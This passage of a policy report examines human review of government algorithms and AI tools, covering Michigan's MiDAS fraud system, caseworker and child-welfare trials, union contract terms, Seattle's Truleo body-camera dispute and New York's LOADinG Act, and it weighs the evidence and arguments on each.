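Almost any human involvement satisfies a ban on "solely" automated decisions, and sole-basis clauses in labor contracts have the same weakness. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and most of the studies Green reviewed found that they did not. Policies on "meaningful" oversight usually ask that reviewers be able to override the system, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. Green argues that each requirement is either unlikely to improve decisions or very hard to meet. If he is right, a contract could give Dietz both authority and information and still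 do little for the applicant.

His other objection is that these policies make faulty systems easier to adopt. Officials can answer doubts about a tool's accuracy by promising that a person will check it. When something goes wrong, they can blame that person. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer.

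Unions have their own reason to worry about missed errors, because their members would take the blame. San José's draft would have made employees "ultimately responsible" for accuracy. The law professor Michele Gilman told Michigan Advance that accountability has to rest with agency officials, who should not be able to blame a vendor or say that "the AI went haywire".

Green does not want governments to remove human reviewers. He proposes that before using a high-stakes tool, an agency justify it in writing, with evidence that people can oversee it, and then get public approval. He thinks officials who expect staff to overrule a tool constantly should improve it or stop using it.

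Green himself says it is an open question how much human oversight could improve, and he cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most empirical work on oversight uses controlled and mostly artificial tasks. Such studies could understate or overstate how well reviewers do on the job. A volunteer judging a stranger's file, for example, knows less than a caseworker and has less reason to care.

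*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats oversight as the joint design of people's roles, the technology and the organization. On that view, the failure of an untrained reviewer with a bad screen and no time is weak evidence that a better arrangement would fail. This is a fair point, but it also supports Green's demand for evidence, since an agency that claims to have a better arrangement ought to be able to test it.

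### Child protection workers with a risk score

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomized trial with a sample of 4,681, provides the strongest evidence against assuming that human judgment is always poor. In the county studied, teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss reports of possible child abuse or neglect. They had a few minutes to decide whether to send an investigator to each family, and they sent one in about 30% of cases.

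For a random set of families, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20. The score predicted how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years, based on past child-welfare records. The teams did not have to consult or follow the score, but they looked at it in at least 73% of decisions. For the other families, the teams worked as before.

Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospitalizations for injuries than children in the comparison group. The teams achieved this by shifting investigations toward children in greater danger, without investigating more families overall or sending more investigators to the children with high scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score saved the teams some of the work of searching a family's history, so they could concentrate on what the new report meant given that history.

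Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better with the score than the score would have done alone. The county could not legally or practically let the software decide by itself, so this estimate rests on modeling and is less certain. The tool's developer also co-leads the research program that includes the study. However, the researchers registered the trial in advance and took the injury figures from hospital records, which the social workers did not write.

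The trial compared workers who had a tool with workers who did not, so it does not show how often those with the tool caught a wrong score. Its conditions were also unusually good for human judgment. Several people discussed each family, the score was only advice, and the teams had the caller's allegation, which the score did not use. Dietz, by contrast, works alone, and her tool places the hold before she opens the file.

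### Caseworkers with a chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in Los Angeles that gave caseworkers at nonprofit organizations difficult questions about benefit programs. Those without a chatbot answered 49% correctly. The others saw chatbot suggestions, whose accuracy the trial varied from 53% to 100%.

The chatbot helped caseworkers with factual questions when it was accurate, according to a summary in *Due Process on Hold* (2026). Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* puts the average improvement in accuracy at 40%, with the largest gains on the hardest client scenarios. If that increase is proportional, caseworkers' accuracy rose from 49% to about 69%. That would be a large benefit for clients, but caseworkers would still be much less accurate than the best chatbot.

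Chen, Esposito and colleagues report in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that newer staff gained the most from the chatbot. This is encouraging for an agency with high turnover, but new staff are probably the least able to recognize a wrong answer. An agency that replaced experienced caseworkers with cheaper beginners and a chatbot might usually get good results but miss the chatbot's worst mistakes.

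These caseworkers advised clients and did not decide their applications. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a smaller experiment, examined more directly whether people notice errors. In it, 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced work with a hidden defect. Participants often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. They ran generic checks or did not look for evidence that would have revealed the problem, and some misread such evidence when they had it. Programming is very different from benefits work, but a neatly written denial notice that uses the wrong income limit has a similar hidden defect.

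### What government workers face

Agencies usually add AI to jobs that are already difficult. *AI and Government Workers* (Shorey, 2025), a study for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, examined uses such as chatbots, summaries and eligibility decisions. Shorey found that the tools can add to employees' administrative work and erode institutional knowledge. Reviewers need that knowledge to spot strange results, so losing it makes them less able to catch the tools' errors.

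Shorey argues that AI deployed without an understanding of what government workers need "will simply create new problems". The Roosevelt Institute also heard conflicting views in closed-door conversations with people involved in public administration, including representatives of technology companies. This kind of evidence helps explain why review fails in an office, but it can't show how many errors a reviewer misses.

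The study also raises the problem that a contract requiring review of an agency's official AI system may not cover other AI tools, such as a chatbot that a caseworker uses to write a summary. In an October 2023 survey, mayors reported that only 2% of cities were using AI. Less than a year later, a survey of senior federal, state and local government workers found that more than half used it regularly. The surveys covered different people, and use was growing, but the Roosevelt Institute suggests that some of the gap comes from employees using AI on their own.

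### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment system is the best-known American case of a benefits agency that removed people from its decisions. It also shows what happened when people took part. MiDAS, by the federal court's account "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", followed fixed rules called logic trees. It could handle an accusation of fraud from beginning to end, as U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* explains:

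1. The system compared employers' wage records with a claimant's reports and flagged a discrepancy.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 days on paper.
3. If no answer came in time, it found that the claimant had committed fraud. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant denied giving false information on purpose.
4. It sent notices demanding the overpaid benefits and a penalty.
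5. If the claimant neither appealed nor paid, it began collecting the debt from tax refunds, and the agency could then garnish wages.

The program had no way to determine whether someone had meant to deceive the agency, although that was what it accused them of.

Michigan's unemployment agency had cut its staff heavily about a year before MiDAS started. It had about 1,200 unemployment insurance workers in August 2012, according to Associated Press' *Michigan unemployment workers to be laid off* (2012). Associated Press' *Michigan To Cut Staff At Unemployment Offices* (2012) reports that the final plan was to cut 432 jobs, leaving about 800 employees. Officials blamed lower federal funding, as fewer people were claiming benefits after the recession, and said that technology and online services would streamline the work. The layoffs therefore had causes other than MiDAS, but they left fewer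 people to check its results.

Fraud cases then rose from 7,164 in 2013 to 25,472 in 2015, according to Bridge Magazine. The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from the agency's first review of the computer's decisions. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives results for a much larger group of cases, excluding those that claimants had appealed.

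| How the agency originally decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Begun by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In most of the findings the agency reversed, the person had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. That distinction mattered because the penalty for fraud could be four times the overpayment. The state charged one plaintiff in the federal case $34,475, of which $28,380 was the penalty.

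The error rate was lower by almost half when humans were involved. The investigators may have helped, but their cases could have been different from the start, perhaps with stronger evidence of fraud. Either way, the agency still reversed more than two in five of their cases, or about 9,900 findings.

Staff involvement did not always prevent errors, partly because staff could make fraud findings using the same logic trees as the computer. Partway through the review, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that wage averaging was a reason for 72% of the reversals in cases with some staff involvement. The agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, so someone who earned $9,000 in the first half and then lost the job would appear to have been working while collecting benefits.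 An employee who applied this rule carefully would have reached the same wrong answer as the computer. The U.S. Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

In another 15% of the reversals, the agency contacted the claimant and got new information. A reviewer with time to call the claimant might have prevented some of those reversals.

Michigan stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015, and a later state law barred fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer had identified. But David Blanchard, a lawyer for the claimants, told Metro Times that many of the "abusive standards" continued under the employees who took over the decisions. A labor contract that replaced the computer with caseworkers would have had the same problem unless it also gave them a way to challenge those standards.

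A consulting company, CSG, had advised Michigan to have an examiner review the decisions its system proposed. The examiner would have needed a manager's approval to reject a proposed decision, so accepting it would have been easier. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they considered it too punitive. Some of that hesitation may have reflected judgment that the software lacked.

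Proving afterward that a person had made a decision was also difficult. In one plaintiff's case, an agency witness said that an examiner had made the fraud findings, but the record showed automatic changes seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. A union enforcing a human-review clause would want a log of who opened each case, how long they had it open, and what they changed.

The consequences lasted for years. In January 2024, a state court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, according to Carr (2024) in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. Some had lost homes or gone bankrupt. A union, the United Auto Workers, helped challenge the system in court through an earlier federal lawsuit, described in the Associated Press's *Michigan settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud cases* (2017).

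### Six minutes per application

An invented example shows how little time a reviewer can have for each application. Suppose Dietz's tool holds 400 applications a week, 10% of them wrongly. If Dietz is the only reviewer and spends her whole 40-hour week on them, she has six minutes for each. If meetings and phone calls take eight of those hours, she has less than five.

The tool wrongly holds 40 applications a week. If Dietz catches 75% of these errors, 10 families remain wrongly on hold, compared with 30 if she catches 25%. Neither rate comes from a study, and neither accounts for applications she wrongly releases. If she also releases 5% of the 360 applications that the tool was right to hold, she adds 18 errors.

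| | No review | Dietz catches 25% | Dietz catches 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong holds that remain | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Correct holds that she releases by mistake | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Total errors | 40 | 48 | 28 |

At the lower detection rate, review produces more errors than no review. Review may still be better, because going without food benefits may hurt a family more than an overpayment costs the state. But the federal error rate leaves out wrongful rejections, so a manager might see Dietz's 18 mistaken releases as a problem and never notice the 10 families she helped.

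Improving the tool could do more than adding a weak reviewer. If the vendor halved the rate of wrong holds to 5%, 20 families would be wrongly on hold each week, even without any review. With the original tool and a reviewer who caught a quarter of its errors, there would be 30. This supports Green's view that governments should fix a bad system before they rely on people to correct it.

### Which contract terms could improve review?

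A caseload limit would give Dietz more time for each application. At ten minutes each, she could review 240 a week, and the county would need another employee working about two-thirds of full time to review the rest. The experiments above did not vary caseloads, so they can't show how many more errors she would catch with the extra four minutes. Teams in the child protection trial also had only minutes per family, but each team had five people, who together could give a case far more attention than Dietz can alone.

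Training is a common promise. According to Green, it reduces some automation bias, but the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system. The county could mix a few cases with known answers into Dietz's normal work to see whether she catches the errors, provided it used the results to improve review and not to discipline her.

In studies that Green cites, explanations did not help people make better use of predictions, and sometimes made them trust wrong ones more. If a contract requires a reason for each flag, it should probably require one that a caseworker can check. Dietz can check "the July pay stub shows $400 more than the form" by looking at the pay stub, but she can do little with "Income risk: high."

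A contract could require the tool to hide its score until Dietz had entered her own view. This term is less familiar but has better experimental support, since people sometimes make better use of an algorithm if they record a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. Reviews would take longer, because Dietz would have to assess each application from the beginning. The requirement would be impossible to meet if the tool placed a hold, because the hold would reveal its result.

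Protecting workers who override an AI system, as San José's union proposed, removes one reason to approve a bad result. The child protection workers were free to disagree with the score, but the trial did not compare them with workers who faced punishment for doing so, so it can't show how much that freedom helped. Allegheny County requires written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides, which Green lists among the practices that need evaluation. An agency that wants written reasons for overrides could also ask for them in a sample of approvals, so that agreeing with the tool is not always less work.

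Error reporting could turn one caseworker's suspicions into evidence about the whole system. In 2014, employees inside Michigan's unemployment agency told Steve Gray, a law professor, that the computer's decisions were a problem. "They weren't getting anywhere inside the agency," he told Bridge Magazine. A contract could require managers to log such reports, investigate them and answer by a deadline, with copies to the union. Even at the lower detection rate, Dietz would record about 520 wrong holds in a year, enough to reveal a pattern such as repeated mistakes about irregular wages. That supports including the clause, though the Michigan case can't show how well it would work. Dietz would also need a promise that her supervisor would not use the reports to lower her performance rating.

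## Do these agreements protect the public or mainly jobs?

Caseload limits, error logs and protection for staff who report faults would help Carol Dietz check the scoring tool. They would also make her job easier or safer, so critics suspect that unions talk about oversight to protect jobs. Most public-sector AI agreements, judging by their wording, do protect employees more than the public. Protecting employees can still help applicants when they and the staff want the same thing, as they often do in a benefits office. It can hurt the public when the employees are officials who need oversight themselves, as in police unions' disputes over body-camera software.

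### The case that they protect jobs

Michael Reitz of the Mackinac Center compares AI to the shipping container. Unloading cargo crate by crate had taken longshoremen weeks. Standard containers cut that to hours and prevailed over union resistance because they served consumers. Reitz thinks union demands should not stand in the way of AI if it gives the public better services at lower cost. He grants that nobody knows whether AI will shrink agencies as much as unions fear.

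The analogy with container shipping is weakest on whether customers can notice errors and go elsewhere. A merchant whose container arrived full of broken china would notice and could hire another shipping line. A family whose SNAP application the tool wrongly rejects may not know that a tool was involved, and it has no competing office to apply to. Competition did some of the quality control for container shipping, but in a benefits office someone has to check the tool's decisions, and that person will probably be an employee.

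Reviewers cost money, though. In *Union Members and Bots, Holding Hands*, Goldsmith (2026), a former mayor of Indianapolis, cites projected New York City budget gaps of more than $23 billion from fiscal 2028 to 2030. He argues that AI gives city leaders an alternative to raising taxes or cutting services. If a county pays for reviewers who catch almost nothing, it has less to spend on the people those reviewers are meant to protect.

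Delay can also hurt applicants. Suppose Dietz's tool wrongly holds 40 applications a week, and another vendor sells one that would wrongly hold only 20. San José's union first asked for 180 days' notice before the city could request bids. Under that rule, Dietz's county would wrongly hold about 500 extra applications while it waited. The rule would protect applicants if the new tool were worse, but the wait is the same whatever the tool's quality.

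When a union defends caseworkers' judgment against an algorithm, that judgment may be no better than the software. New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS), which investigates child abuse and neglect, commissioned a report in which its own staff said the agency was more punitive toward Black families. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) describes those interviews, which date from 2020. The New York Civil Liberties Union analyzed ACS data and found bias at each stage of a case.

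### Should unions help set public policy?

An older objection is that public-sector unions could gain too much influence over public policy. Harry Wellington and Ralph Winter, two Yale law professors, made this argument in *The Limits of Collective Bargaining in Public Employment* (1969). If a union pushes up a private company's prices, customers can go elsewhere, which limits what the union can win. Residents can't easily do without police or schools, so a strike by public workers puts heavy pressure on a mayor to settle. Other groups with claims on the same government can't apply comparable pressure.

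AI makes this worry more pressing because a software setting, such as the cutoff on Dietz's tool, can be a policy. If the county and the union set that cutoff between themselves, applicants and taxpayers have no say in it. Norway's negotiators excluded decisions that mainly concerned the public for much the same reason.

Seattle's police contract shows how much bargaining can change public policy. The city passed an ordinance on police accountability and then negotiated over it with the Seattle Police Officers' Guild. The City of Seattle's *Agreement* with the guild, which runs through 2027, prevails wherever it conflicts with the ordinance. The city also agreed not to use the ordinance's subpoena powers against officers or their families until it has bargained over those powers. An elected government signed the contract, but residents who supported the ordinance got less than it originally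 provided for.

The objection has less force against most of the AI agreements described earlier. Many public employees can't legally strike, and many employers may refuse to discuss the choice of technology. Most of the signed terms are also so mild that it's hard to see them as a union takeover of policy.

Keeping unions out wouldn't put the public in charge, either. ACS officials decided largely among themselves to use a risk-scoring algorithm, which they launched in 2018 with little public scrutiny. Several lawyers and advocates who work on child welfare learned of it only from The Markup. A better answer to Wellington and Winter would be to give the public its own say. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil-liberties evaluation of one AI product, recommends democratic authorization before police use such tools, independent testing of their claimed benefits and continuing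 public input.

### Labor's reply, and an audit in New York

Unions reply that the people who do the work notice problems first, that review needs staff, and that a contract protects employees who speak up. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a November 2026 brief in a series with the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute, makes a version of the first point, arguing that workers are best placed to identify how AI affects their jobs and what protections they need. That is plausible, but knowing how a tool affects your job is different from knowing how it affects applicants. The brief's examples of safeguards unions have won, limits on surveillance and protections against displacement, both concern workers.

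Odetty Tineo, political director of the New York City employees' union DC 37, testified at a state senate hearing in January 2026 (summarized in Gonzalez, 2026, *Hearing Report*). She said that about 1,500 clerical jobs handling SNAP and Medicaid were vacant, and that the city was in no hurry to fill them because it expected AI to do the work eventually. She also said that child-welfare workers had no formal way to resolve a disagreement with an algorithm that marked a family as high-risk.

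Both claims come from a union that wants those jobs filled, but that doesn't make them wrong. An agency with 1,500 empty posts has fewer people to notice mistakes. Whether filling those posts would improve oversight depends on what the new employees would do, since clerks who only scanned documents would add little.

Tineo and DC 37's executive director, Henry Garrido, also cited an audit of an ACS algorithm. In the testimony that Rodriguez quotes, Garrido said the tool relied on decade-old data and "clear proxies for race and socioeconomic status". Neither account names the audit, but it was probably the agency's own technical audit, which The Markup obtained through a public records request.

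That audit supports much of what DC 37 said. ACS built the tool from cases in 2013 and 2014, and its 279 variables include a family's neighborhood. But the auditors were more cautious than Garrido, writing that some variables "may act as partial proxies for race". The tool ranks families whom ACS is already investigating, so that specialists can give some of those cases a second look. Garrido's testimony suggested that it determines eligibility, and Tineo's suggested that it chooses which families to investigate, but it does neither.

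DC 37's testimony, as reported in these accounts, also omits a finding in the tool's favor. The tool predicted which past cases had ended in severe harm better than the agency's earlier criteria, such as whether a child was under one year old. Those criteria were simple rules, so the comparison doesn't show that the tool predicts harm better than an experienced social worker. Because severe harm is rare, the auditors expected the tool's predictions to be wrong more often than right.

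The case only partly supports the idea that front-line staff see errors first. Tineo said long-serving employees had questioned the work. But ACS does not tell caseworkers when the algorithm flags a family, so they could disagree with the resulting instructions without knowing that a score had prompted them. Journalists revealed the audit, helped by a city law that required agencies to list their automated tools. DC 37's members would have been more useful critics with a right to see the scores and the audit.

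The argument that union contracts protect critics is stronger. They commonly require "just cause" for discipline, which means the employer needs a good reason, and an arbitrator can often reverse an unfair punishment. Dietz therefore has less reason to fear losing her job if she tells her manager that the tool is misreading pay stubs. Seattle's police officers also have a just-cause clause, which can protect officers whom the public wants disciplined.

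### Police unions and body-camera software

Truleo, a Chicago company, sells software that transcribes the audio from police body cameras and alerts supervisors to insults, threats and other signs of misconduct. Its chief executive, Anthony Tassone, says many departments review less than 1% of their footage. Software like this could therefore greatly increase scrutiny of officials who can detain people and use force.

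Seattle's police began using Truleo, a program that analyzes body camera video, in 2021. Carter's *Decision to halt program analyzing Seattle police bodycam video under scrutiny* reports that the department renewed its contract on January 15, 2023, for two years at $400,000. Eight days later, a police car struck and killed Jaahnavi Kandula, a 23-year-old student. The police guild's vice president, an officer sent to the case, phoned the guild's president, Mike Solan. The vice president's body camera recorded him laughing and saying that Kandula "had limited value". He later said he was mocking the way lawyers would argue. The department canceled the Truleo contract on February 7.

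Solan has said that the department ended the contract the same day he complained to the police chief, according to Open Vallejo (2023), a California newsroom that obtained records of the cancellation. He told Axios (*Seattle police union accuses department of "spying" on officers*, 2023) that the software changed working conditions and that the department should have negotiated over it. The department told Open Vallejo that it acted in light of reactions to news coverage, which had included privacy concerns from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Washington. In a statement that Carter reports, it cited labor concerns and an apparent lack of interest from the city council.

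The union's pressure very likely contributed to the cancellation, since the department said so. The evidence that the guild wanted to hide the recording is much weaker. The officer said he had not known that his camera captured the call, although Carter reports that the officer seems to notice at the end and switch the camera off. Nothing in these accounts shows that Truleo flagged the call before the cancellation, and a department employee later found the recording without using the software. Solan also had an ordinary reason to object, because most employees would dislike learning that their employer had been scoring their conversations for two years.

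The council later changed its position and set aside $250,000 for Truleo in November 2023, but the department had not renewed the contract when WBHM's *Human reviewers can’t keep up with police bodycam videos* appeared the next year. Solan said then that he did not oppose the product and wanted to negotiate its use. The guild's current contract would give him roughly that, because it requires notice and good-faith talks before significant changes to working conditions, but it leaves the introduction of automated methods to the city. The guild got more through pressure in 2023 than those terms would guarantee.

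Vallejo, California, had a similar dispute a year earlier. In January 2022, the police union's lawyers sent the chief a grievance and a demand to stop using Truleo because he had introduced it without bargaining. According to Open Vallejo (2023), the chief offered to meet and confer, but the opposition continued. He left office that fall, and his successor canceled the contract about a month after taking over. Shortly before the successor was promoted, a Truleo employee had reminded him that supervisors had not reviewed incidents the software had flagged.

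Someone writing from Truleo's Twitter account told a civil rights lawyer that the new chief "shut it down" after the software began to reveal unprofessional conduct. The claim comes from a company that had just lost a customer. But the union had also tried to block an interim police auditor by making the same legal argument it made about the software, that the city had not consulted it properly. The argument worked in both cases, and the city never put an independent auditor in place.

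Residents probably lost something in both cities. WBHM describes an independent study of Truleo at two other agencies. In Aurora, Colorado, the software reduced the rate of encounters with low professionalism, and in Richland County, South Carolina, it nearly doubled the rate of highly professional behavior among the deputies it monitored. Some officers admitted tailoring their behavior to the scoring rules, which reward explanations of more than 25 words, but a driver who gets a polite explanation may not care about the officer's motive.

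Officers still have good reason to want a person to check the results. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026) reports that AI models missed basic details, such as whether an officer had handcuffed someone or drawn a gun, in one case out of four. Truleo works mainly from transcripts, so its error rate may be quite different. But requiring supervisors to watch the footage before disciplining anyone would protect officers from such mistakes without hiding real misconduct.

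Some restrictions go much further. In Philadelphia, police policy bars discipline based on spot checks of video, and the former head of the city's civilian oversight body told ProPublica that the police union had pushed for the rule. Tassone told ProPublica that most departments using Truleo keep its findings private under pressure from unions and management. The footage can embarrass managers as much as officers, so the unions don't deserve all the blame.

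These cases are awkward for Dietz's union because it would make the same demands. Truleo scores an officer's conversations, much as the benefits tool counts Dietz's releases. CUPE's proposed ban on using digital workplace data for discipline would protect them both. Dietz would have one less reason to leave a wrongly held application on hold, but an officer who insults or threatens people could avoid discipline.

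A union could write the clause more narrowly, for instance by banning override counts from evaluations while allowing investigations of how an employee treated a member of the public. Dietz would lose little under that version, but a police union might resist it.

Police unions also object to software that isn't used to watch officers. San Diego's police department is considering software that helps officers write reports, and the head of its officers' union opposes it for now (McWhinney, 2026, *Head of Cop Union Opposes AI-Police Reports*). A false sentence in a police report can put someone in jail, so this opposition might protect the public whatever the union's reasons.

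### A union on the claimants' side

The best example of a union helping to challenge a harmful public system is in Michigan, where the United Auto Workers took part in the federal lawsuit over MiDAS, the program behind thousands of false fraud accusations. Autoworkers claim unemployment benefits when plants lay them off, so the union's members had much the same interest as other claimants, but in Seattle and Vallejo the members were the people under scrutiny.

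The Michigan case shows what a union can do with lawyers and money that a single claimant may not have. It is weaker evidence about labor agreements, because the union fought MiDAS in court and not through a grievance. The union also doesn't deserve all the credit, since the state had stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases well before the lawsuit settled.

### Motive, wording and effect

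People who argue about these agreements often confuse what the union wants, what the contract requires and what happens to the public. Reitz's criticism is mostly about what unions want, and the comparison of clauses with the five conditions is about what contracts require. Neither can show what happens to the public, such as how many wrongly rejected families get their benefits.

A union that cares only about jobs can protect the public better than one that cares about applicants. Suppose two counties use Dietz's tool, which wrongly holds 40 applications a week in each, and both sign a clause requiring a caseworker to review every hold. In the first county, the union cares only about saving 12 jobs. It saves them, so caseloads stay low and reviewers catch 75% of the wrong holds, leaving 10 families a week wrongly on hold. In the second, the union cares deeply about applicants but trades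 review time for a raise, and its members catch 25%, leaving 30 families a week wrongly on hold.

The agreement could easily fail to protect the public. If the first union's 12 members approved every score without reading the file, the county would pay 12 salaries and all 40 families would keep waiting. A union that wants to protect jobs could produce either outcome, so neither critics nor unions can prove whether a clause works by pointing to the union's motives.

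A union's motives still help predict what it will do later. A union that mainly wants to protect jobs will probably give up access to error rates before it gives up a ban on layoffs, and it may not pay to arbitrate a case in which only applicants were harmed. Applicants therefore have reason to care about the union's priorities even when the contract looks good.

An agency could measure the effect. Dietz's county could introduce its review clause in a randomly chosen half of its offices first, then have experienced staff recheck a sample of holds and rejections from every office. Agencies may resist such tests. An ACS spokesperson told The Markup that it was not feasible to design an experiment on how the extra reviews affected families, but Grimon and Mills ran a similar experiment in their child-protection trial.

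## Do statutes and staff councils give stronger oversight than contracts?

Under a contract, people applying to Carol Dietz's office depend on what her union asks for and what the county will agree to. A legislature can require human review without any bargaining. New York's legislature did so in 2024 but repealed the requirement before it took effect. In Germany, elected staff councils can delay software that most American unions could only ask to discuss, but the constitution limits their say over decisions about the public. Statutes and staff councils can protect employees better than many contracts do, but neither gives a wrongly rejected applicant a claim of her own.

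### New York's human-review rule

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government Act, known as the LOADinG Act, in December 2024. As signed, the act barred state agencies from using an automated system to deliver public assistance benefits, or in other work that materially affected people's rights, safety or welfare, without "continued and operational meaningful human review". It also barred them from buying such a system without that review. An amendment two months later deleted this text, which appears in brackets in New York State Assembly's *New York Assembly Bill A00433* (2025), the twin of the amending bill.

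Most contract clauses fall well short of the act's definition of meaningful review. The definition required reviewers to understand the system's risks and limitations, be trained to use it, and have the authority to approve, deny or modify its decisions. These requirements would have met the conditions of information and authority, and part of the condition of capacity. But the definition set no minimum time per case, and the section named nobody who could enforce it.

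It also left federal programs run by the state out of its definition of a public assistance benefit, which would seem to exclude SNAP. Dietz's applicants would have had to rely on the broader wording about people's rights and welfare, and her county would have had to count as acting on behalf of a state agency.

None of this ever bound an agency. New York governors often sign a bill after privately agreeing with legislative leaders on a second bill to change it, called a chapter amendment. Manhattan Institute's *New York’s LOADinG Act* traces the act through two rounds of this:

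| | December 2024 | February 2025 | December 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of decisions about the public | Required | Repealed | Partly restored | Repealed |
| Impact assessments | Required | Repealed | Restored | Repealed |
| Employers bound by the job protections | State agencies | State agencies | School districts and public universities added | Counties, cities, towns, villages and community colleges added |

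The changes confused even the act's supporters. In a memo backing the expansion, NYSUT (2025), the state teachers' union, wrote that a February amendment had required human review of automated systems that use AI, but the amendment had removed that requirement, as Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended* confirms.

The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, concludes that an accountability law turned into a job-protection law. The sequence of changes supports that description of the result. The sponsor added the job protections three days before the legislature passed the original bill. Most of them survived every revision, but the first amendment removed a ban on giving AI future work that employees would ordinarily do.

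It is harder to tell whether unions gave up human review to keep the rest, because the negotiations left almost no public record. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez's sponsor memo for the first amendment called some of the original provisions unnecessarily burdensome, and she has blamed Hochul for weakening the transparency rules. NYSUT's memo also argued for human review, but as a way to protect the role of public employees. CSEA's *Protecting Local Government Employees from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a flyer from a large public employees' union, lists disclosure of employment tools and protection from displacement among the new law's benefits. It doesn't mention human review, which was still formally in the law that January. CSEA may have known that the repeal was coming.

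### What the LOADinG Act protects now

The current rules are in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8831* (2026). A public employer's use of AI may not cause anyone to lose a position, hours, wages or benefits, and may not impair an existing union contract. The employer also may not transfer "existing duties and functions" from its employees to an AI system. These rules apply whether or not a contract mentions AI, so a union that failed to negotiate a ban on replacing workers with AI now has similar protection by law. But the rules expire on July 1, 2028, while the AI terms that Pennsylvania negotiated with its caseworkers' union have no end date.

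The ban on transferring duties might bring back some human review indirectly. Suppose that before Dietz's county bought its tool, caseworkers decided which applications to hold for missing documents. If the tool now places those holds by itself, her union could argue that the county has transferred an existing duty, and it would not have to show that anyone had lost working hours. The argument would be stronger if the tool rejected applications, since deciding eligibility is the core of a caseworker's job.

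But the ban would only keep the task with a person, who could still approve the tool's recommendations in bulk. It might not apply to a new task, such as scoring every application for errors if nobody had done so before. Like the subcontracting argument in Michigan, the ban does not depend on a tool's accuracy.

The Manhattan Institute argues that the ban prevents AI from doing almost any task civil servants do now, and so prevents almost any gain in productivity. That seems too strong, because a caseworker who uses AI to find a figure in a long file still has the same duty and does it faster. The institute accepts that a drafting assistant might fall outside the act on a narrow reading. It is more convincing when it says that the act does not define "displacement" or "duties", and that cautious managers may avoid useful tools because nobody has interpreted those words.

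The definition of AI also narrows the protections. Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 103-E* defines an AI system as one that may "directly impact the public", such as by influencing decisions about benefit eligibility. Dietz's scoring tool would probably qualify if it used machine learning. But the definition excludes basic automation and rule-based systems that take predetermined actions. Michigan's MiDAS used fixed logic trees, so there would have been a good case for excluding it.

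### Who can enforce the act?

The act does not assign anyone to enforce it and gives applicants no right to bring a claim. The Manhattan Institute expects most disputes to go to New York's Public Employment Relations Board, which hears complaints between public employers and unions. A union might also file a grievance if AI impaired its contract. The institute found no reported disputes under the act, but it notes that charges and grievances usually are not public until they are decided.

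A dispute in Nassau County suggests what a case under the act might look like. In September 2025, CSEA filed a charge alleging that the district attorney's office had used automated systems to enter case information, work that union members had done, often on overtime. The county was not yet subject to the act, so the union relied on its contract and on bargaining law. It could now also cite the act's ban on transferring duties, and that claim would not require it to show that the county should have negotiated.

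If the system also entered defendants' details wrongly, the defendants would have no part in the case, just as Dietz's applicants would have no part in a charge over her tool.

### Human review by executive policy

New York still has a rule on human decisions, but it is in a policy that officials can rewrite. The January 2024 version, NYS Office of Information Technology Services' *Acceptable Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024), required staff at state bodies to make the final decisions where AI affects the public. It said that "Automated final decision systems are not permitted" and also covered local governments that used state-run computer systems. This is clearer than most contract language about who decides, but the policy's examples blur the rule. They list as acceptable the use of a well-tested system to "automate processes with periodic auditing", which an agency could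 cite to defend automatic holds.

The office may amend the policy at any time and grant exceptions. It revised the policy in March 2025 and again in June 2026. According to *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026), the June version lets agencies assess the risks of their AI tools largely on their own. It dropped a provision that would have required some agencies, including the Labor Department, to assess those risks with the technology office.

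Compliance has been poor. An April 2025 audit by the state comptroller found that the four agencies it examined had no formal requirements for human oversight of AI, Government Technology reported. The state also had no process for checking whether agencies followed the policy's oversight rules, according to the Manhattan Institute. Even when a policy requires a person to decide every case, an agency that never wrote that requirement into its own procedures has little guidance to give caseworkers on what it means.

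The state's first public inventory of AI systems, published in December 2025, was supposed to make such systems visible. Zou found that only 13 of roughly 100 agencies had reported anything, for a total of 19 programs. The list included a translation tool and companion robots for older people. It left out chatbots that helped at least seven county social services departments with a surge in calls about SNAP and other benefits. It also left out software that a child-welfare contractor used to monitor and train caseworkers.

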